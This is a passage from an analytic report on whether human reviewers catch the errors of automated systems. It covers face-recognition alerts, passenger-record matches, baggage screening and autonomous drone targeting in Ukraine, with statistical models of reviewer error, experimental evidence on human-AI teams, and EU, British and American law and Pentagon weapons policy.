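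CSIS also says that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. Its percentages imply a range from 3.5 times (from 20 to 70 per cent) to eight times (from 10 to 80 per cent). Compared with highly skilled pilots, the gain would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times, so much of the improvement may come from making up for weak pilots. CSIS adds that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine. This is hardly separate evidence, since it follows almost directly from the percentages. A success rate of 12 per cent means about eight drones per hit, and one of 75 per cent means 1.3. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated the figures in April 2026 but added no support for them.

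"Success" here means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius of the target. A drone can score 80 per cent by reaching the vehicles its pilot marked, even if a tenth of those vehicles were civilian. The percentages therefore do not measure precision in the sense used for police alerts.

### How errors differ without a reviewer

An automatic trigger acts at the full false alarm rate f, because no reviewer rejects a share c of the false alerts. If the reviewer rejected 80 per cent of them, roughly what untrained people managed with difficult pairs of faces, a designer who removes the reviewer has to cut f to a fifth of its value to keep wrongful attacks at the same level. Raising the threshold can do this, but the weapon will then miss more real targets. If the reviewer was a tired pilot watching a flickering picture, c may have been much lower, and f would not have to fall as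 far.

In the third design, no person notices when fog, snow or darkness has made the classifier's scores unreliable. The weapon attacks if the score is high enough, whatever caused it. CSIS adds that ruined towns confuse both recognition software and trained operators, but an operator who can't make out the target can fly on without attacking.

Both armies also try to cause errors by setting out inflatable tanks and dummy artillery. If a classifier can't tell a dummy from a tank and there are ten dummies for each tank, only about one attack in 11 hits a real tank, however good the classifier's test results were. Mostly these attacks just waste drones, but a dummy in a village street can draw an attack onto the houses around it. CSIS says software can recognize some decoys that fool people, if engineers keep retraining it on recent pictures.

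Drones that run the same program make the same mistakes. The Fourth Law's lock-on module costs $50 to $100, and dozens of manufacturers fit it to their drones. If one classifier is adopted as widely, its errors will be too. Suppose an army launches 100 drones a night and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. If the errors are independent, about one drone a night attacks the wrong vehicle, and ten or more do so less than once in ten million nights. Now suppose every drone's classifier misreads the same model of ambulance, and such ambulances are in the search area on one night in a hundred. The average is still one error a night, but on the night the ambulances are there, all 100 drones attack them.

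Field experience gives little warning of this kind of fault. An army that flew these drones for 50 nights would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no errors, and might conclude that the classifier was safe. Pilots also share habits and prejudices, but they vary more, and they can warn each other after the first mistaken strike on an ambulance, while drones that have lost their links can't receive a warning. But testers who find a shared fault in one copy know that every copy has it, and a single update corrects every drone still on the ground. Ukrainian companies favour small models partly because engineers can retrain them quickly.

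A crew that loses its connection to a drone also loses the chance to abort, so the jamming that makes autonomy attractive also prevents the crew from calling the drone back. VTC News reports that one crew lost contact completely with a Bumblebee as it neared the ground in a dive on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka. At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, a drone that locks on from a kilometre away takes 40 seconds to hit, long enough for someone to walk more than 50 metres.

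### What autonomy can improve

The Borysivka attack also shows the case for autonomy. A reconnaissance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone crew at the warehouse. Two other pilots had already attacked it, but jamming had brought down both of their drones. The Bumblebee's pilot and navigator compared its camera picture with a digital map, confirmed the building and switched on the lock. The drone then hit the outer wall without further help. A drone that falls after losing its signal still carries its explosives, so fewer failures can also mean fewer warheads landing in places nobody chose. If one or two drones replace eight or nine, fewer warheads fly over the area.

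Fatigue and panic also do not affect guidance software. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Such short training helps an outnumbered army, but it also leaves operators with less practice at telling one vehicle from another.

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine need only do better than the soldier it replaces. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, described this argument in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts, and observed that human conduct in war does not always set a very high standard. Evidence that a classifier hits fewer civilians than pilots do, on the same roads and in the same weather, would be a strong reason to use it.

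The gains reported from Ukraine don't provide that evidence, because they come mainly from drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen. They show that software can fly the last kilometre better than a pilot who is losing the signal. An army can use that software and still have a person choose the target. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable also resist jamming, and they keep the pilot connected. Both sides turned to them in 2024 and 2025, and the Institute for the Study of War thought Russian developers had done so to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature.

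The case for the third design is strongest where no cable or radio reaches and almost everything in the area is a target, such as a column of armour on a road that civilians have left. The ICRC observed in 2021 that armies mostly confined autonomous weapons to such conditions, using them for limited periods against certain military objects, away from civilians and under close supervision. A commander without a drone that can get through may shell the same road with unguided artillery, which could do more harm than a weapon whose classifier is right nine times in ten. On a busy road with one military truck among 200 vehicles, the same weapon would mostly hit civilians.

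## How to tell whether a human check works

A designer who removes the human reviewer from a weapon needs to know c, the share of false alerts the reviewer was rejecting, to judge how much the machine must improve. Police forces and armies rarely publish c. They can usually produce a record of approvals and rejections, but that record alone is not enough to calculate it.

### Approval and override rates

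A reviewer's approval rate alone does not show whether the review catches errors. Suppose a reviewer approves 990 of 1,000 alerts, or 99 per cent. If the ten rejected alerts were the only false ones, the reviewer made no mistakes. But if 500 alerts were false and the reviewer rejected ten at random, about 495 false alerts got through.

If P is the precision of the alerts before review, and d is again the share of correct alerts that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then:

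approval rate = P(1 − d) + (1 − P)(1 − c)

The record contains only the approval rate, on the left-hand side, so P, c and d are all unknown. Even a force that knows P can't work out c and d from the approval rate alone. If 90 per cent of alerts are correct, a reviewer who makes no mistakes approves 90 per cent of all alerts, and so does one who rejects a tenth at random.

To find c and d, someone has to know which alerts were correct and count the reviewer's decisions on correct and incorrect alerts separately. Street policing provides a few alerts whose correctness is known, because officers establish the identity of the people they stop. But London's police counted only ten false alerts in a year, and when an operator rejects an alert, the force usually never learns whether the person was on the watchlist.

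### Planting known errors

Airports get round this problem by creating cases with known answers. Their software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners at one European airport found 88 per cent of these planted threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. At many airports, an EU regulation requires screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

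The test works only if the planted threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the pictures, and the ratings suggested that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for bags. Screeners who learn to spot pasted-in pictures could score well and still miss a real gun. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95 per cent, far above the 12 per cent at the European airport. An airport should therefore also run another kind of test, such as sending an inspector through the checkpoint with a dummy weapon.

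Planted threats also counteract people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an artificial baggage task in which misses became four times as common when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. When targets are rare, people become more inclined to answer "nothing there", and they look at fewer objects before deciding, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

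For an officer who reviews face matches in London, false alerts are the rare target, so the effect would make the officer more inclined to accept every alert. The size of the effect for face alerts is uncertain because these experiments used bags, letters and medical images.

Most attempts to help people detect rare targets have failed. *Individual differences* describes seven experiments in which researchers tried, among other things, slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. Unequal rewards helped in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

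Chen and Howe compared planting targets with double reading, in which two people check each picture and a third settles disagreements. Volunteers searched noisy pictures, 4 per cent of which contained a target. With planting, one person checked each picture, and the planted targets raised the share with a target to 44 per cent. The workload was the same for both methods. In the version with tumour-like shapes, planting made volunteers more willing to report a target, so they found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They were about equally good at telling pictures with a target from those without one.

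A police force that plants false alerts should therefore expect both c and d to rise, which is worthwhile where acting wrongly is much worse than holding back. It should plant them at a steady rate all year, because reviewers tested for only one week would be most suspicious then. With 100 planted false alerts, a measured c of 50 per cent would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, far better than London's ten real false alerts allow. The software must also stop an approved test alert before it reaches an officer or a pilot.

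### Recording the person's answer first

An auditor can find out why reviewers miss errors if the reviewers record their own answers before they see the machine's. Suppose a force plants 200 false alerts and its reviewers accept 80 of them, so that c is 60 per cent. If the reviewers first answered "different people" in 160 cases and then abandoned 40 of those answers, the main problem is deference to the machine. If they first answered "different people" in only 120 cases and kept all those answers, the problem is skill or poor pictures, and telling them to trust the machine less would not help.

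A force can also test whether reviewers do better when they judge a case before seeing the machine's answer, by showing the answer first in a random half of cases. The gain from judging first may be modest, since a "same person" label raised the rate of false matches by six percentage points in Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment. There is little evidence on order in real work. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health-care studies, in which clinicians who considered the machine's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which clinician and machine handed work from one to the other, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of whose answer came first.

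It is hard for reviewers to judge a live alert without knowing the machine's answer, because the alert itself reveals it. The software could also send them pairs of faces that scored below the threshold, so that receiving a pair would no longer imply a match. This would add to the reviewers' work, and in air defence there is no time for it.

### The person, the machine and both together

Some experiments measure how well people do alone, how well the machine does alone, and how well they do together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 such experiments. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

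Combinations of people and machines did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the machine, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the machine was again right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the machine.

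In the filter model, adding a person lowers accuracy when the reviewer rejects more correct alerts than false ones, that is, if:

c / d < P / (1 − P)

At a precision of 90 per cent, a reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to reject a false alert as a correct one. At 99.44 per cent, the precision London's police report, they must be about 178 times as likely. A reviewer who rejects 50 per cent of false alerts (c) and 10 per cent of correct ones (d) is only five times as likely. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. If wrongly acting is H/B times as bad as wrongly holding back, the required ratio is P / (1 − P) divided by H/B, where P is the precision. If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the required ratio drops from 178 to 1.8, and the same reviewer is worth having.

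The newer evidence mostly agrees with the 2024 result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them different from the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also excluded simple classifiers, so these figures provide little direct evidence about face matching or target recognition. Results were better when people and machines did different parts of the task, as when software searches a crowd and an officer checks a passport.

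*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants whether their answers had been right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in those studies (g = 0.12) than in the others (g = −0.17), but the difference may be due to chance, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Explanations were associated with worse results when participants got no feedback (g = −0.31), which is a reason to be cautious about the explanations that made Israeli personnel less averse to a targeting system. An officer who stops someone learns within minutes whether the match was right, while an analyst who approves a name for a strike may never find out.

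### Two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of false alerts, and either can stop an alert. If their mistakes are independent, 4 per cent of false alerts get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they look at the same misleading display and make the same mistakes, 20 per cent get past both, and the second reviewer catches none that the first missed.

Most pairs of reviewers will fall somewhere between making independent mistakes and always making the same ones. If one false alert in ten is so convincing that everyone accepts it, and each reviewer independently misses about 11 per cent of the rest, each misses 20 per cent overall and about 11 per cent get past both. A force can measure this overlap by having both reviewers separately judge 200 planted false alerts. When each reviewer misses 20 per cent, about eight alerts should get past both if their mistakes are independent, compared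 with about 22 in the example above and 40 if they always miss the same ones.

Chen and Howe report an earlier finding that when one of two searchers misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. Adding reviewers can even increase misses. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed how students sorted pictures of blood cells, 10 per cent of which were cancerous. On average the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote missed more as the number of voters grew. When most people misjudge a case, adding voters makes it more likely that the majority will be wrong.

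Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. They planted images with known answers and gave people feedback on them. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the planted images showed a cancerous cell than when a fifth did. Organisations can therefore reduce a bias that reviewers share by changing the mix of planted images, which adding more reviewers with the same bias would not do.

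A second reviewer also raises d, the share of correct alerts that are wrongly rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 per cent of correct alerts, and either can stop an alert, together they reject 19 per cent. EU law requires two people to confirm certain face matches. Such a rule protects people best if the second reviewer has different evidence and doesn't know what the first decided.

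### Warnings about error

An easier measure is to warn reviewers that the machine makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of cells in two colours. A simulated AI system advised them and was always wrong about one type of sample, which made up 10 of the 60 pictures. The table shows how often volunteers got those samples wrong.

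| Experiment | What volunteers knew about the AI | Wrong answers where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations" are correct | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 2 | General warning that AI can err | 17% |
| 2 | No warning | About 30% |
| 3 | General warning that AI can err | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
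| 3 | Had no AI advice | 4% |

The general warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third, which repeated it. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, warned volunteers still made eight times as many of these errors as people who worked without the AI. The warning seemed to help after the researchers switched the AI off, when warned volunteers got 15 per cent of such samples wrong, compared with 24 per cent for unwarned volunteers.

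A reviewer who is warned about a machine's average error rate still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. In the first experiment, the volunteers who had received no information about accuracy estimated the machine's error rate most closely (22 per cent, against a true rate of 17), yet they followed its bad advice most often. A more useful warning would list the cases in which the machine fails, such as dark pictures or vehicles seen from an unfamiliar angle.

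### Workload, refusal and records

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Participants were happier with other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades. A police force can find out how many alerts its reviewers can handle by planting errors at the same rate in quiet and busy hours and comparing c, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If c halves when alerts double, the force needs more reviewers or fewer alerts. A legal minimum review time, such as the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for weapons, can't replace this measurement.

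Reviewers also need the power to stop the action. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: an overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to see when to intervene, be in a fit state, and want to do the job properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, the correct cancellation at Kenwood High School failed, because the police came anyway.

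Reviewers can also have the formal power to refuse but be penalised for using it. An auditor can check how often superiors overruled a rejection, and whether reviewers who wrongly rejected an alert faced worse consequences than those who wrongly approved one. If the organisation punishes only missed targets, reviewers have good reason to approve when in doubt, and more training won't remove that incentive.

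All of this requires records. For each case, the log should include the score, the threshold, what was on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer's first and final answers, the time taken and the eventual outcome. It must include rejected alerts, because nobody can estimate d without them. It should also include a random sample of cases that raised no alert, so that someone can look for targets the machine missed.

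### Questions to ask

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" with the vague environmental claims that companies make in greenwashing. They advise readers to ask what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it. For a security system, that means asking:

1. In tests with known answers, what share of the machine's errors did reviewers reject, and what share of its correct results? How many cases were in the test?
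2. How accurate are the machine alone, the person alone and both together on the same cases?
3. What can the reviewer see or find out that the machine did not use?
4. Do reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's?
5. If two people check, how many planted errors got past both?
6. How many seconds does a reviewer have for each case in the busiest hour?
7. When did someone last refuse, did the refusal stop the action, and what happened to that person afterwards?
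8. Who outside the organisation can inspect the log, including the rejected alerts?

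## Rules for police and border systems

The law does not address most of the questions above. Legislators and courts have mainly asked the simpler question of whether a machine made a decision alone or a person took part in it.

### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law for companies and most public bodies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises with safeguards, or the person has explicitly agreed to. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, traces the rule to the EU's 1995 data protection directive, so the wording predates modern face recognition.

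A separate EU law of 2016, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police forces. Its Article 11, reproduced in *Chapter II Principles* (2020) on the British government's legislation website, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that harm someone's legal position or significantly affect them. Only a law can authorise such a decision, even if the person consents, and that law must at least let the person demand that a human intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, need further safeguards.

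Both rules depend on the word "solely". An officer who glances at a face match and approves it has taken part in the decision, so on a literal reading neither rule applies. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this gap with guidance adopted in 2018. Under the guidance, token human involvement does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. It doesn't state how many errors a competent reviewer should catch.

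### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in a case about credit. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people for lenders on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96 per cent according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

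In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating a probability about someone.
2. It must rest solely on automated processing. A computer had produced the score from personal data, and nobody disputed that.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

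Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision, because it played a "determining role" in what the bank did. The judges also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

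In security work, too, one organisation often produces a score and another acts on it. The ruling concerned the GDPR, not the police directive, but the two use nearly the same words, and a court could apply the same reasoning where officers almost always act on an alert. Verfassungsblog's commentary points out that the same score may count as a decision when one bank uses it and only as information when another does, and that the agency that produced it would have to know which in advance. A company that sells face recognition to 20 police forces would likewise need to know how carefully each force reviews the alerts.

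The test also suits identification badly, because the judges looked at how often the recipient followed the score. A bank can't check whether a loan will go bad next year, so following the score nearly every time does suggest that it has no judgement of its own. But an officer who checked every face match correctly would still approve more than 99 per cent of London's alerts, by the police's own figures, and a court counting approvals might conclude that the machine decides. The court would need to know what officers do with the wrong matches.

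### A duty to review passenger matches

The CJEU went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about passenger records. The Ligue, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged the Belgian law that put the EU's passenger-record directive into effect. The Court upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading.

They noted that in 2018 and 2019 human review had shown at least five in six automated matches to be incorrect. This did not make the system unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, they held, but its suitability "essentially depends" on the review working properly. They then set conditions for the review:

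- Each country must give its reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime, and for spotting discriminatory results.
- Reviewers may not pass a match on unless it gives rise to a reasonable suspicion.
- Where the machine and the reviewer disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer's result.
- The unit must document its processing, including the human review, and a court hearing a challenge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them.

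The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weightings without human review. One reason was that reviewers might be unable to understand why such a program had produced a match, which would make their check pointless. A network that engineers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so it may fall outside the wording of the ban, but reviewers would find it just as hard to understand.

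The five-in-six figure measures how often reviewers rejected the computer's matches, but not how often they were right to do so. The judges made the system's legality depend on how well reviewers tell true matches from false ones, but did not ask anyone to measure this.

### The EU's AI Act

According to *When is a decision automated*, an article on automated decisions in EU law, the GDPR's protection depends on whether a decision is "solely" automated, while the protection of the AI Act of 2024 depends on whether a system is "high-risk". Remote biometric identification is on the high-risk list, so the Act covers such a system even if it only advises an officer.

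The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the Act's article on human oversight, with amendments up to July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since general warnings that AI can err had no consistent effect in the experiments with an invented disease.

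For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A recital (an explanatory note that introduces the Act), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, loosens this rule: the two can belong to the same organisation, one can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. The article does not require the second person to judge without knowing the first one's answer, although two people who make the same mistakes protect little better than one. Countries can also drop the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if their law treats it as disproportionate, so it may not apply where a wrong match leads to an arrest.

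The Act restricts live face recognition more heavily. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains that the Act bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places but does not ban the sale of such systems. The ban has three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start using the system and apply for approval within 24 hours. No decision that harms someone's legal position may be based solely on the system's output. London's practice of scanning crowds for about 17,000 people would be hard to fit into these exceptions.

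The Act's rule on predicting crime also distinguishes advice from decisions. WilmerHale notes that the Act bans assessing someone's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits, but allows software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover military target lists or weapons. It would apply to software that an army shares with border police when the police use it. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date of the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported. The two-person rule is not binding until then, but the restrictions on live face recognition have applied since February 2025.

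### Britain

British police follow their own version of the 2016 directive. According to *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, forces may base a significant decision solely on automated processing only where the law requires or authorises it. The ICO has put this guidance under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025.

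The new Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. This is better than "solely" alone, because an officer who approves every alert without looking would not count as meaningfully involved. But the Act also loosens the rule on solely automated decisions. Police can now take most of them if they tell the person and allow them to object, ask for a human and contest the result. They can postpone these safeguards where they would harm an investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision soon afterwards. Decisions that rest on biometric identification still need explicit consent or legal authority.

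British judges have not always accepted that a human check makes up for a flawed tool. Ed Bridges, whose face South Wales Police had scanned in Cardiff, won in the Court of Appeal in 2020, partly because the force had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to scan faces, and had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match, but the judges replied that people make mistakes too, particularly in identification.

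The Home Office consulted on a legal framework for police face recognition from December 2025 to February 2026. When the consultation opened, England and Wales had no statute written for the technology. Forces relied on common-law powers, data protection and human rights law, and policies such as British Transport Police's ban on acting on an alert alone.

### American limits on arrests

American rules come mostly from states and cities, and the most common one bars police from arresting someone on the basis of a face match alone. A Washington State law passed in 2020 forbids police to use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion that an arrest requires. When agencies use face recognition for decisions with legal effects, the law also requires review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. Maryland adopted a similar limit on arrests in 2024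 and listed the serious crimes for which police may run a search.

The Detroit case shows how little a rule against arrests based solely on a face recognition match can achieve. The detective held a line-up, so the match was no longer the sole basis for arresting Robert Williams, but the witness had seen the thief only in the video used for the match.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15 per cent of the men such searches return are guilty, and that the witness picks the suspect 80 per cent of the time if he is guilty and 70 per cent of the time if he is an innocent lookalike. Her choice raises the chance of guilt only to about 17 per cent. If instead the suspect's phone was near the shop at the time, which might be true of 90 per cent of guilty men and 1 per cent of innocent ones, the chance rises to about 94 per cent. The phone evidence raises it more because it is independent of the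 search, and the words "sole basis" do not require that independence.

Under the settlement that Williams reached with Detroit in June 2024, police there may not arrest someone on the strength of a face search, or of a line-up that follows directly from one. Before putting a person in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. It also paid Williams $300,000, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years. The terms bind only Detroit, so a detective in another city may still be able to run the same kind of line-up.

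### Does a required check excuse a bad tool?

Ben Green, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, studied 41 policies of this kind for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found little evidence that people can do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty tool by pointing to the person who checks it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues quote his conclusion that oversight rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". As an example, they cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role and so gave companies a reason to claim that one did.

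The passenger ruling partly fits Green's description. Because a human review followed, the judges accepted a system that was wrong at least five times in six. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objects in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that this error rate should have been proof enough that the analysis was unsuitable. But low precision alone does not prove that, since an imprecise first filter can be useful if the second one works. Besides requiring human review, the Court limited the databases, banned self-learning criteria and let judges examine the criteria. Those limits protect passengers even when a reviewer is careless.

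The obvious reply to Green is that things would be worse without the check. The operators in the Metropolitan Police's early trials rejected 16 of 42 alerts, and without them officers would have tried to stop those people too. In the example crowd of 100,000, a mediocre reviewer rejects half of the software's roughly 100 false alerts. Whether this answers Green depends on what the police would have done without a rule allowing them to rely on a reviewer.

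| What the force would do without a review rule | False alerts acted on without the rule | False alerts acted on with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Use the software anyway | 100 | 50 |
| Not use the software | 0 | 50 |

In the first case, the rule prevents 50 wrongful stops. In the second, it causes 50, but the force also finds 16 wanted people it would otherwise have missed. Both cases are realistic, because police used face searches for years before most of these rules existed, while courts might have struck down the passenger system without its reviewers.

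Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to obtain public approval. He does not propose removing the human from systems already in use. His proposal would address the problems in both rows of the table, because a police force would have to produce its reviewers' error rate before first using the tool. None of the European, British or American rules described here sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. EU aviation law comes much closer, since it requires X-ray screeners at many airports to retrain if they find too few planted threats.

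## Rules for weapons

The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Armed forces must obey the general law of war, and beyond that each government makes its own policy. The United States has published a detailed policy, which does not require a person to approve each strike.

### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't specify when they must exercise that judgment. A commander who sends a drone to search a road for an hour, knowing how the drone behaves and who uses the road, can exercise that judgment before launch, even if nobody sees the truck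 that the drone hits.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the Pentagon's 2012 policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase it did not use. The 2023 version does not use it either. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving "appropriate levels" of human judgment undefined in both versions. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's gun and an air strike on a house need different kinds of human attention. But without a definition, people outside the Pentagon will find it hard to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

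The directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons determine how much scrutiny a weapon gets. A weapon that can choose its own targets counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon sent to attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

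Homing missiles that find their targets after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. A crew that fires at a column two minutes after a scout reports it may meet that condition. If the report is an hour old, the same missile may home in on whatever has arrived since.

Unless exempt, autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The table applies a plain reading of the rules to weapons and software described earlier, as if the Pentagon were buying each of them.

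| System | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that locks on to a target its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx, or Patriot in automatic mode against missiles | Autonomous, supervised, defensive | No |
| Harpy searching an area for any radar | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that searches a road for trucks with a classifier | Autonomous | Yes |
| Sentry gun that fires at people without a soldier's approval | Autonomous | Yes |
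| Software that ranks people or buildings as targets | Probably not a weapon system | The directive does not apply |

The defensive exemption covers only supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. It depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, so a Patriot battery that mistakes a Tornado jet for a missile would still be exempt. The exclusions in Americans for Responsible Innovation's five-second proposal have the same gap. The last row of the table matters more, because evidence from Gaza suggests that approving names from a ranked list can be as weak a check as any other there.

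Before development, the three officials have to verify that the weapon can complete its attack within the time and area the commander intends, and will otherwise break off or ask an operator for further input. They also check that its target selection takes account of risks to everything that is not a target, and that engineers plan to test it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Before fielding, they verify the test results, the training, a legal review and the arrangements for detecting changes in the environment or the data. Such monitoring matters for systems like the radar network in Shaya's experiment, which recognised vehicles far less reliably in new scenes than in familiar ones.

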